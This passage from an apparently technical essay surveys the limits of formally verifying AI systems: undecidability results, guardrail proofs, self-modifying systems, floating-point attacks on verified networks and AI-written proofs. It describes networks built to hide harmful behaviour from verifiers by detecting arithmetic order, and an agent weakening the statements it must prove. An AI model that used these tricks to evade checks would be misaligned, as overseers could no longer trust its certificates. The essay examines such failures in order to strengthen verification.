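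A more serious objection is that the argument applies only to verifiers that query the model. The value of θ is stored in the classifier's weights, so a verifier that reads them can compare θ with 0.05 without running the classifier. Agarwal's definition gives the verifier the whole model, but the proof assumes that two models with the same test results must receive the same verdict, which doesn't follow if their weights differ. Bound propagation and branch and bound both use the weights, which is how they cover untested inputs.

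The objection also applies to Agarwal's claim that the testing barrier would remain even if P = NP. If P = NP, Sälzer and Lange's proof that the problem is in NP would imply a sound, complete and fast verifier for the linear specifications that Reluplex handles, even over an infinite set of inputs.

The trilemma still holds if P ≠ NP, because NP-completeness is then enough to establish it. It rules out a verifier that quickly settles every property of every network. The testing argument supports a narrower conclusion, that outsiders who can only query a closed model cannot certify its behaviour on untested prompts unless they know something else about how it works.

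### The argument that NIST published

In June 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2026) announced that a mathematical proof supports continuously monitoring and updating the security of AI systems. The proof is in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025), where Vassilev, a NIST researcher, concludes that any set of guardrails will let some adversarial prompts through.

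The proof adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that any consistent set of rules strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. Vassilev considers a checker of proofs about prohibited prompts, and statements of the form

"Every program that outputs x is longer than n bits",

where x is a prohibited prompt. There are infinitely many prohibited prompts, since one can always make one longer by adding harmless text. Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, so for most of these prompts the statement is true.

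A program can go through all prompts and all proofs until the checker accepts a proof of this statement for some x, and then output that x. The program needs about log₂ n bits to store n, and the rest of its code has a fixed length, so for large n the whole program is shorter than n bits. By outputting x, it would make the statement false. A checker that accepts only valid proofs can therefore never accept one for such a statement, although many of the statements are true.

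These unprovable statements concern how far one can compress a prompt, not whether it is harmful. Suppose a policy prohibits every prompt that contains the word "bomb". Infinitely many such prompts exist, so the theorem applies, and no checker can prove every truth about their compressibility. But a filter that searches for the word blocks all of them, so the theorem doesn't rule out a filter that catches every prohibited prompt.

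Vassilev also gives a version for models with a finite context window. A filter for such a model could in principle list every prohibited prompt, so the existence of unprovable truths again does not imply that some prompts evade the filter.

The paper's discussion of ambiguous language is a better argument for updating guardrails. Vassilev's example is "Show me how people break encryption systems used by banks", which could be a question about history or cryptography, or a request for help with an attack. A filter may be unable to distinguish these because the text doesn't contain enough information. Vassilev advises operators to keep searching for new adversarial prompts and to update their policies against them, which is sensible because harm is difficult to specify, not because of Gödel's theorem.

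### No finite rulebook

The halting problem has more direct consequences for AI agents that write and run programs. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a gatekeeper that reads each program before it runs. It has one rulebook for allowing programs and another for refusing them, and each verdict needs finite evidence that a machine can check. The table shows what such evidence can establish for three rules.

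| Rule | Can evidence confirm every violation? | Can evidence confirm every case of compliance? |
|---|---|---|
| Safety: the program never performs a forbidden action | Yes | No |
| Confidentiality: its published output is the same whatever the secret is | No | No |
| Response: it eventually answers every request | No | No |

Running a program until it performs a forbidden action confirms that it is unsafe. Confirming that it never will can be much harder. One of Pérez-Acle's examples is a program that searches for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and performs the forbidden action if it finds one. This program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture, which Pérez-Acle describes as an open problem, is true. If an arbitrary computation replaces the search, deciding whether the program is safe means solving the halting problem.

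Even a violation of confidentiality can be impossible to confirm. If the program has published an output for one value of the secret but not yet for the other, no general method can determine whether the second output will ever appear.

Every sound rulebook fails to certify some safe program about as long as the rulebook's own checking code. That program searches for evidence that the rulebook certifies it as safe, and performs the forbidden action if it finds any. A sound rulebook never certifies the program, because certification would lead it to perform that action. The search therefore never ends, and the program does no harm.

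A time limit of T steps makes all three rules decidable, because the gatekeeper can run the program for T steps in a sandbox. But no checker that is always right can be much faster than that in the worst case. A program could run the checker on itself and, if the verdict came early enough, do the opposite of what it predicted before time ran out. Safety is also decidable for a program limited to m bits of memory, because it has at most 2ᵐ states, but checking some programs takes on the order of 2ᵐ steps, which is about 10³⁰ for 100 bits.

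The theorem rules out a rulebook that certifies every safe program and no unsafe one. Pérez-Acle shows that a useful gatekeeper needs only a checkable set that contains every program it must allow and none that it must refuse. It can then reject safe programs outside that set. The Airlock for tool calls, described earlier, works this way, running only calls that come with a valid proof.

Difficult programs also seem to be rare among randomly generated ones. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, and about 1.6 percent of those that could be classified were unsafe. Running each program for 128 steps revealed every violation. This is limited reassurance about an AI agent trying to get past the gatekeeper, because such an agent would not choose its programs at random.

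### Systems that rewrite themselves

A proof about today's model may not hold for tomorrow's version. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, accepts that the safety of a single fixed, finite system is decidable, though perhaps at an impossible cost. The paper's new theorem concerns systems that modify themselves. If Φ is the rule that turns each version into the next, no algorithm can decide for every program x whether

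x is safe ⇔ Φ(x) is safe.

The theorem assumes that the programs can compute any computable function and that safety depends only on their behaviour. A program that never answers must count as unsafe, both before and after the change Φ. Φ must also make at least one safe program unsafe, and the changed program's behaviour must depend only on the original's behaviour. Under these conditions, keeping the same safety status after the change is a property of behaviour that some programs have and others lack, so Rice's theorem applies to it.

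Gumbau Mezquita concludes that no algorithm can decide whether a system known to be safe now will still be safe after its next change. This is true for some of the rules that the theorem covers, but not all. For example, a rule Φ that replaces every program with the same unsafe one meets all the theorem's conditions, yet an algorithm can correctly answer "no" for every system that is safe now.

The paper also concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate. But the theorem doesn't cover rules that never turn a safe program into an unsafe one, and a developer can choose such a rule. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) describes a gate that accepts a modification only after proving that it is safe. With this gate, if the first version is safe, every later version is safe too, as with an inductive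 invariant, even if the system never stops changing.

The gate also rejects safe changes that it cannot prove safe. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that no gate that always reaches a decision can accept every genuine improvement and reject everything else. A gate can check every candidate if there are finitely many proposals and each evaluation has a fixed limit, but "improvement" then means only a better score within that limit. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* also requires the expected number of good changes the gate accepts to grow without bound, which excludes a gate that rejects everything.

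Gumbau Mezquita argues that a second AI cannot solve the problem by supervising the first, because a supervisor able to verify a general AI would itself be one and would need its own supervisor. This is a good objection to a supervisor that has to work out for itself what another system will do, but it has less force if the first system must supply a proof, since a small program can check a proof that was very hard to find. The theorem leaves open a system that refuses to change without a proof, because it only excludes an algorithm that predicts, for every program under any rule that meets the theorem's conditions, whether the next change preserves the program's safety status.

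### Building from proved parts

Melo and colleagues conclude from Rice's theorem that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary system is aligned, but that developers can build systems from parts already proved to have a property, combining them only by operations that preserve it. Every system built this way has the property, and there are infinitely many such systems.

The construction also has to guarantee that the system halts. An ordinary network always halts, because each layer performs a fixed number of calculations. A language model that generates text in a loop might never produce the end token, so the program around it needs a limit on the number of steps. An agent that calls the model repeatedly needs another limit for its own loop.

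If a system always halts and its input has L bits, checking all 2ᴸ inputs is enough to decide whether it satisfies a computable judge. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that a decidable question may still take too long to answer, and that a system that always halts may still be misaligned. They suggest limiting the problem to a size such as 2⁸⁰ instead of 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰. Even 2⁸⁰ checks would take about 38 million years at a billion per second, so practical proofs would have to cover many inputs at once.

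Their most practical proposal is a filter. A judge reads each response, and if it rejects one, the program returns a fixed response that the judge accepts. This guarantees that the judge accepts every response the program returns, whatever the network's weights are, provided that both the network and the judge halt. The guarantee is only as good as the judge, and no judge can decide some properties, such as honesty, from the response alone. Approving each response separately also doesn't ensure that an agent's whole sequence of actions is acceptable.

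Applying the same idea inside a trained network would require much more. Addition, multiplication and ReLU all preserve the guarantee of halting, so every network built from them has it before training begins. Similarly, a sigmoid at the end of a classifier keeps its score between 0 and 1 for any weights. But "never reveals private data" depends on the weights, since the same layers could output a customer database after different training.

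A developer would therefore need a contract for each part of the network and a proof that the contracts together imply the privacy rule. Training changes the weights millions of times, and each change could break a contract. The developer could allow only changes that preserve every contract, but this might prevent the model from learning some useful abilities. The developer could instead train freely and attempt the proof afterwards, which would mean verifying a network that nobody designed to be verifiable. Melo and colleagues favour building in the guarantees from the start, but they report no experiments and leave language models to future work.

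## From a proof to a deployed model

A proof that a trained network meets its specification applies to a mathematical function with one particular set of weights. Users get answers from computers that round their arithmetic and run software that the developer may update every week. The served model can therefore violate the specification even though the proof is valid.

### Rounding errors

Computers often store a network's numbers to about seven significant digits, and language models commonly use formats with only two or three. Any addition may round its result, so the order of the additions matters. In the common 32-bit format,

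(1 + 100,000,000) − 100,000,000 = 0, but

1 + (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) = 1.

The first sum loses the 1 because 100,000,001 has too many digits for the format. Graphics processors order their additions for speed, and the order can change with the hardware or with the number of requests they handle at once.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that attackers can exploit floating-point error in verified networks. They looked for images that a complete verifier had only just certified as robust, where a tiny numerical error decides the outcome. Close to those images, they found others that the real network misclassified, even though the verifier had ruled this out. They also constructed networks for which an incomplete verifier gave wrong results.

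A verifier can account for its own rounding errors by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so that the exact result always lies between them. But the deployed network also makes rounding errors, as Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) point out in *No Soundness in the Real World*. Someone could build the sum above into a network and make its behaviour depend on the answer. A verifier might then prove the network safe because the exact answer is 1, while a computer that gets 0 would run a hidden harmful behaviour. Szász and colleagues built networks that detect the order or precision of the arithmetic in this way, and used them to mislead every verifier they tested.

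Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a network, but a supplier who wanted to pass an inspection could build one. For other networks, it is usually enough to prove the property with a margin that covers rounding error. If rounding can shift each score by at most 0.001, a proof that the right class leads by more than 0.002 also covers the rounded network. A verifier can instead model every rounding step, as Sena and colleagues' tool did for a three-layer network, but the result holds only for one order of operations.

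### Checking the checker

Verifiers are large programs, and eight of the thirteen tools in the 2026 competition returned at least one answer that the organisers rejected. One way to avoid trusting them is to make each verifier output a proof that a much smaller program can check.

Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022) did this for Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*. The idea works on the small network from the section on single passes, y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), with x between −1 and 1 and the property y ≤ 1.5. When x is positive, y equals x, so a violation would require

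1.5 < y, y ≤ x and x ≤ 1.

Together these give 1.5 < 1, which is impossible. When x is negative, the same argument works with −x in place of x. The verifier may have needed a long search to find the right cases and inequalities, but the checker only has to combine the inequalities and confirm that the cases cover every x. In larger networks, the verifier also supplies a multiplier for each inequality, which the checker applies before adding them up.

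Marabou could produce these proofs for the aircraft collision-avoidance networks in almost all cases, with little extra computation. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues later wrote a checker in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in prover, and proved the checker correct. The checker uses exact arithmetic, which removes rounding errors from the check but not from the deployed network.

Lean and Rocq, the proof assistants behind much of the work in this section, each use a small program called the kernel to check every step of a proof, however it was found. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that this makes proofs an ideal task for language models, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model can try again. Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which six checkers accepted Claude's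 proof, 17.4 million lines of Lean, although no human had read it.

Using several checkers protects against a bug in any one kernel. This matters more when AI writes the proofs, because a language model could exploit such a bug. Keles (2026) reports in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that people now consider this possibility when they discuss new Lean proofs.

A correct kernel does not rule out bugs in the code around a verified program. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how testing a verified version of the compression program zlib with random inputs revealed a buffer overflow, a memory error that attackers can often exploit. The error was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that Lean programs use while they run. The privacy library SampCert runs in an Amazon service after a custom tool converts the verified code into its final form. Users must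 trust that tool (Lean, 2026).

Symbolic Software (2026) published five vulnerabilities in libraries from Cryspen, a company known for formally verified cryptography. Cryspen replied with an article on the strengths and limits of formal verification. A buyer would need to know which functions the proofs covered. For this reason, Keles wants people to stop calling software "formally verified". Descriptions should instead name the proved properties and the parts that users still have to trust.

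### Which changes void a certificate

A certificate for a language model needs the same precision, because developers rarely leave a model unchanged. They fine-tune it (train it further on new examples), quantise it (store its weights with fewer digits to save memory) and rewrite its system prompt (the standing instructions that precede every conversation). The table shows how these changes affect three kinds of certificate from earlier sections. "Void" means that the proof no longer applies, although the property may still hold.

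| Change | Proof about a single pass | BEAVER's bound for one prompt | Rule that a separate program enforces, such as the Airlock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Void | Void | Valid |
| Quantisation | Void unless the margin is large enough | Void unless the margin is large enough | Valid |
| New decoding settings | Valid | Void | Valid |
| New system prompt | Void if the input leaves the proved region | Void | Valid |
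| New tools | Void if their descriptions move the input out of the region | Void if the prompt describes them | Void until the contract covers them |

The last column has the most entries marked "valid" because those proofs don't depend on the model. But if the separate program is a filter, developers have to measure its miss rate again after fine-tuning.

A bound on v(p), the probability of a violation, can survive a small change if there is room to spare. Suppose quantisation shifts every token's score by at most η, for every text that the model could be continuing. In the softmax formula, the numerator and the denominator can each change by a factor of at most exp(η), so no token becomes more than exp(2η) times as likely. For responses of up to L tokens,

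new v(p) ≤ exp(2ηL) × old v(p).

With η = 0.01 and 32 tokens, the factor is 1.9, so a limit of 0.001 becomes 0.0019. With η = 0.1, the factor is about 600 and the limit becomes 0.6, which is almost useless. The same formula covers fine-tuning and rounding, but it needs a proven value of η, and testing a few prompts gives only an estimate. Verifying the quantised model directly is often simpler, since that is the version people will use.

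A similar formula bounds the effect of some decoding changes. Top-p sampling with a threshold of 0.9 divides the probabilities it keeps by at least 0.9 at each step, so a 16-token response can become at most (1/0.9)¹⁶ ≈ 5.4 times as likely. Greedy decoding has no such limit. If the first token of a harmful answer has a probability of 0.02 and every alternative is slightly less likely, greedy decoding picks that token every time.

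A new system prompt changes the input, so the verifier has to start again. For short responses, BEAVER is fast enough that a developer could run it before every release. The certificate should identify the exact weights, software version, decoding settings and system prompt, so others can check whether the served model still matches.

### Proofs written by AI

Until recently, repeating a proof for each release was impractical for most software. The standard example of a large verified program is seL4, an operating-system kernel with about 8,700 lines of code. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) says that seL4's specification alone took years of expert work.

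In September 2026, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reported that Claude had written 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days, producing the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem. Anthropic's project with the company Theorem on open-source libraries, mentioned in the previous section, followed a month later.

That project started from fuzz tests. A fuzz test feeds a library enormous numbers of random inputs through a small program, called an entry point, and watches for crashes. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes turning these tests into proofs. Each test already implies a specification:

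for every input under 64 MB, the program exits normally.

"Normally" means without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion (a check the programmers wrote into the code). The number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits, so fuzzing could never cover them all. Claude proved the statement for 239 entry points in 123 libraries, and Rocq's kernel checked the proofs. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

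The proofs run to about 180 million lines. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) gives about 600,000 lines of proof for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, or 33 lines per instruction. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. It separately proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib follows the published standard for its format.

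The proofs are about compiled code, so they don't require trusting the compiler, but they do rely on a mathematical model of the processor and of Linux. The processor design is RISC-V, which is simpler to model than the x86 design used in most PCs and servers. Another team has started work on x86, and *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents that team's first complete proof for an x86 program running on Linux.

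EconoTimes lists further conditions: each program has a single thread and a fixed memory budget, and the guarantee covers only the chosen entry points. The guarantee does not rule out other bugs, so a library that never crashes could still return the wrong answer. Anthropic has published proofs for the programs that needed no changes, along with the specifications it could not prove, and has invited others to check them.

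Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini*, report that agents from Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Code verified a richer property: the core cryptographic protections of the messaging app Signal, down to the machine instructions. The proof covers a small test program for one-to-one messaging, not Signal's whole library. They give its length as over three million lines of Lean, while EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) puts the total at about 6.5 million.

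Human experts decided what the agents should prove. Schock (2026) reports in *AlphaProof Code* that the process took four weeks and that people had to review only about one percent of the code base. As a test, DeepMind put two previously fixed bugs back into a copy of the code. For each bug, the system produced a checked proof that the copy was insecure.

### Why the method does not transfer to weights

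Jason Gross and Rajashree Agrawal, two of the people behind Anthropic's project, also led the work on compact proofs for small transformers. The models that find the largest of four numbers have fewer weights than there are instructions in a program like the one OpenNET describes, yet even the best compact proof guaranteed a lower accuracy than the models actually achieve.

Part of the difference is that code is written to do something specific. Programmers had already written the fuzz tests, and zlib has a published standard, but no such document defines a harmless response. However fast a prover is, someone still has to supply the statement to be proved.

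Programmers also divide code into functions, give each one a job, and usually have a reason to believe it works. A proof can follow those reasons, and once a prover has established what a function does, it can reuse the result wherever the program calls that function. Training produces weights without any such plan. If the structureless errors in many networks have no short explanation, as Gross and colleagues suspect, a better prover would not help, because no short proof would exist.

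When a bug kept Claude from proving that a program was safe, Claude could change a few lines and prove the corrected version. Developers can retrain a network on a counterexample, but that may change its behaviour on many other inputs and invalidate earlier proofs.

The software that runs a language model is ordinary code, and proving that it never crashes or overwrites memory looks feasible with these methods. Such a proof would be useful because an attacker who breaks into the server can bypass every filter. But it would also hold for a model trained to leak private data, since that model would run on the same code with different weights.

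AI-written proofs are more promising for the components around a model. A sandbox, a mail program or a gate for tool calls has a well-defined function and a modular structure, and several of the guarantees in earlier sections depend only on these components. AI might also reduce the work of explaining networks. Since a wrong explanation cannot make a compact proof false, an AI system could propose thousands of explanations and keep whichever gave the best bound. Nobody has yet shown this works for a complete language model.

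### Proving the wrong statement

As proofs become easier to produce, getting the specification right matters more. Novaknown reports that about 38 of 290 computer-checked files that OpenAI released in October 2026 did not state the theorem that the accompanying paper claimed. A kernel cannot detect this mistake because the proof it checks is valid.

In an example from Tolmach and Klaus, a language model had to formalise a deliberately false step: if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the right answer is 45). The model declared x to be a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows from an impossible condition, so the false statement became provable. In another study they cite, Lean accepted 89.5 percent of the formal statements an AI agent produced, but only 60.5 percent of all its statements kept the original meaning.

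The same thing could happen with a chatbot. Suppose an AI system writes the definition of C, the set of prompts for which the model must not reveal private data, and by mistake no prompt satisfies it. The claim "for every prompt in C, the model reveals no private data" is then true of every model, including one that always reveals it. Tolmach and Klaus warn that an agent rewarded for completing proofs has an incentive to weaken the statement it has to prove.

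A formal model of a system can fail to match the system itself. When researchers asked Claude for a formal description of how the database Etcd keeps its copies consistent, it produced essentially the textbook version from the original research paper. The description passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. Across leading language models, such descriptions scored nearly 100 percent for correct syntax and about 46 percent for agreement with the code.

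DeepMind's test with the two old bugs suggests a partial remedy. A developer could fine-tune a copy of the chatbot to leak addresses and run the verifier on it. If the verifier "proves" that the leaking copy is safe, either the specification or the verifier is wrong. Passing this test would rule out an empty C, but not every subtler mistake. People still need to read the specification, which is much shorter than the proof.

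### Guaranteed safe AI and its critics

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes an ambitious way to use proofs in AI safety without having to understand a network's weights. The proposed systems have three parts: a world model that describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that provides a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification relative to the world model.

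A large neural network could propose a plan or program, which the verifier would then check. Dalrymple and colleagues credit Eric Drexler with an earlier design that separates specifying a problem, solving it and checking the solution. In the drone example from the section on bounded model checking, the world model is just the equation for the drone's movement and the limit on the wind.

Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that this approach cannot deliver strong guarantees about the physical world. A proof concerns symbols, and it applies to reality only as far as the symbols describe it accurately. In Dickson's view, the threats that worry people most are too complex to model, and nobody could measure the world in enough detail to supply the starting conditions. For instance, whether a new molecule is dangerous depends on how it interacts with a human body, which no one can describe completely.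 At best, proofs would provide guarantees about rough approximations over short periods.

One reply is that an incomplete world model can still be useful if it errs on the side of caution. The drone's model allows every wind up to a limit instead of predicting the wind, and the proof covers them all. This works when engineers can name a limit that real conditions will not exceed and that is tight enough for a useful proof. But for an AI system that talks to people, a model that allowed every possible human reaction would include someone using a harmless chemistry lesson to hurt somebody, so hardly any response would count as safe.

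Dalrymple and colleagues also include checks during operation in their approach. If the wind exceeds the limit assumed in the proof, a monitor can detect that the proof no longer applies and order the drone to land. This works only if the monitor detects the problem in time and a safe action is available. A car can usually brake, but an AI system cannot take back a weapon design it has already sent.

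Dickson also expected AI to be of little help with formal verification until it was too late. The results of 2026 are strong evidence against that prediction for software. They are much weaker evidence against the main objection, because the Anthropic and DeepMind proofs concern programs whose behaviour follows from a processor's instructions. Engineers design processors to follow their specifications closely, but there is no comparable specification for biology or human behaviour.

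Keles reaches a related conclusion without appealing to physics, by comparing software to a car. Engineers can define what the engine must do, but the comfort of the seat depends on taste and on who is sitting in it. Keles expects proofs to work well for databases and other engine-like parts of software, and considers it hopeless to fully verify the parts closest to the user, though single properties of them may still be provable. By that standard, proofs are suited to a requirement that a chatbot not reveal a given list of addresses, but not to most of what people mean by a good answer.
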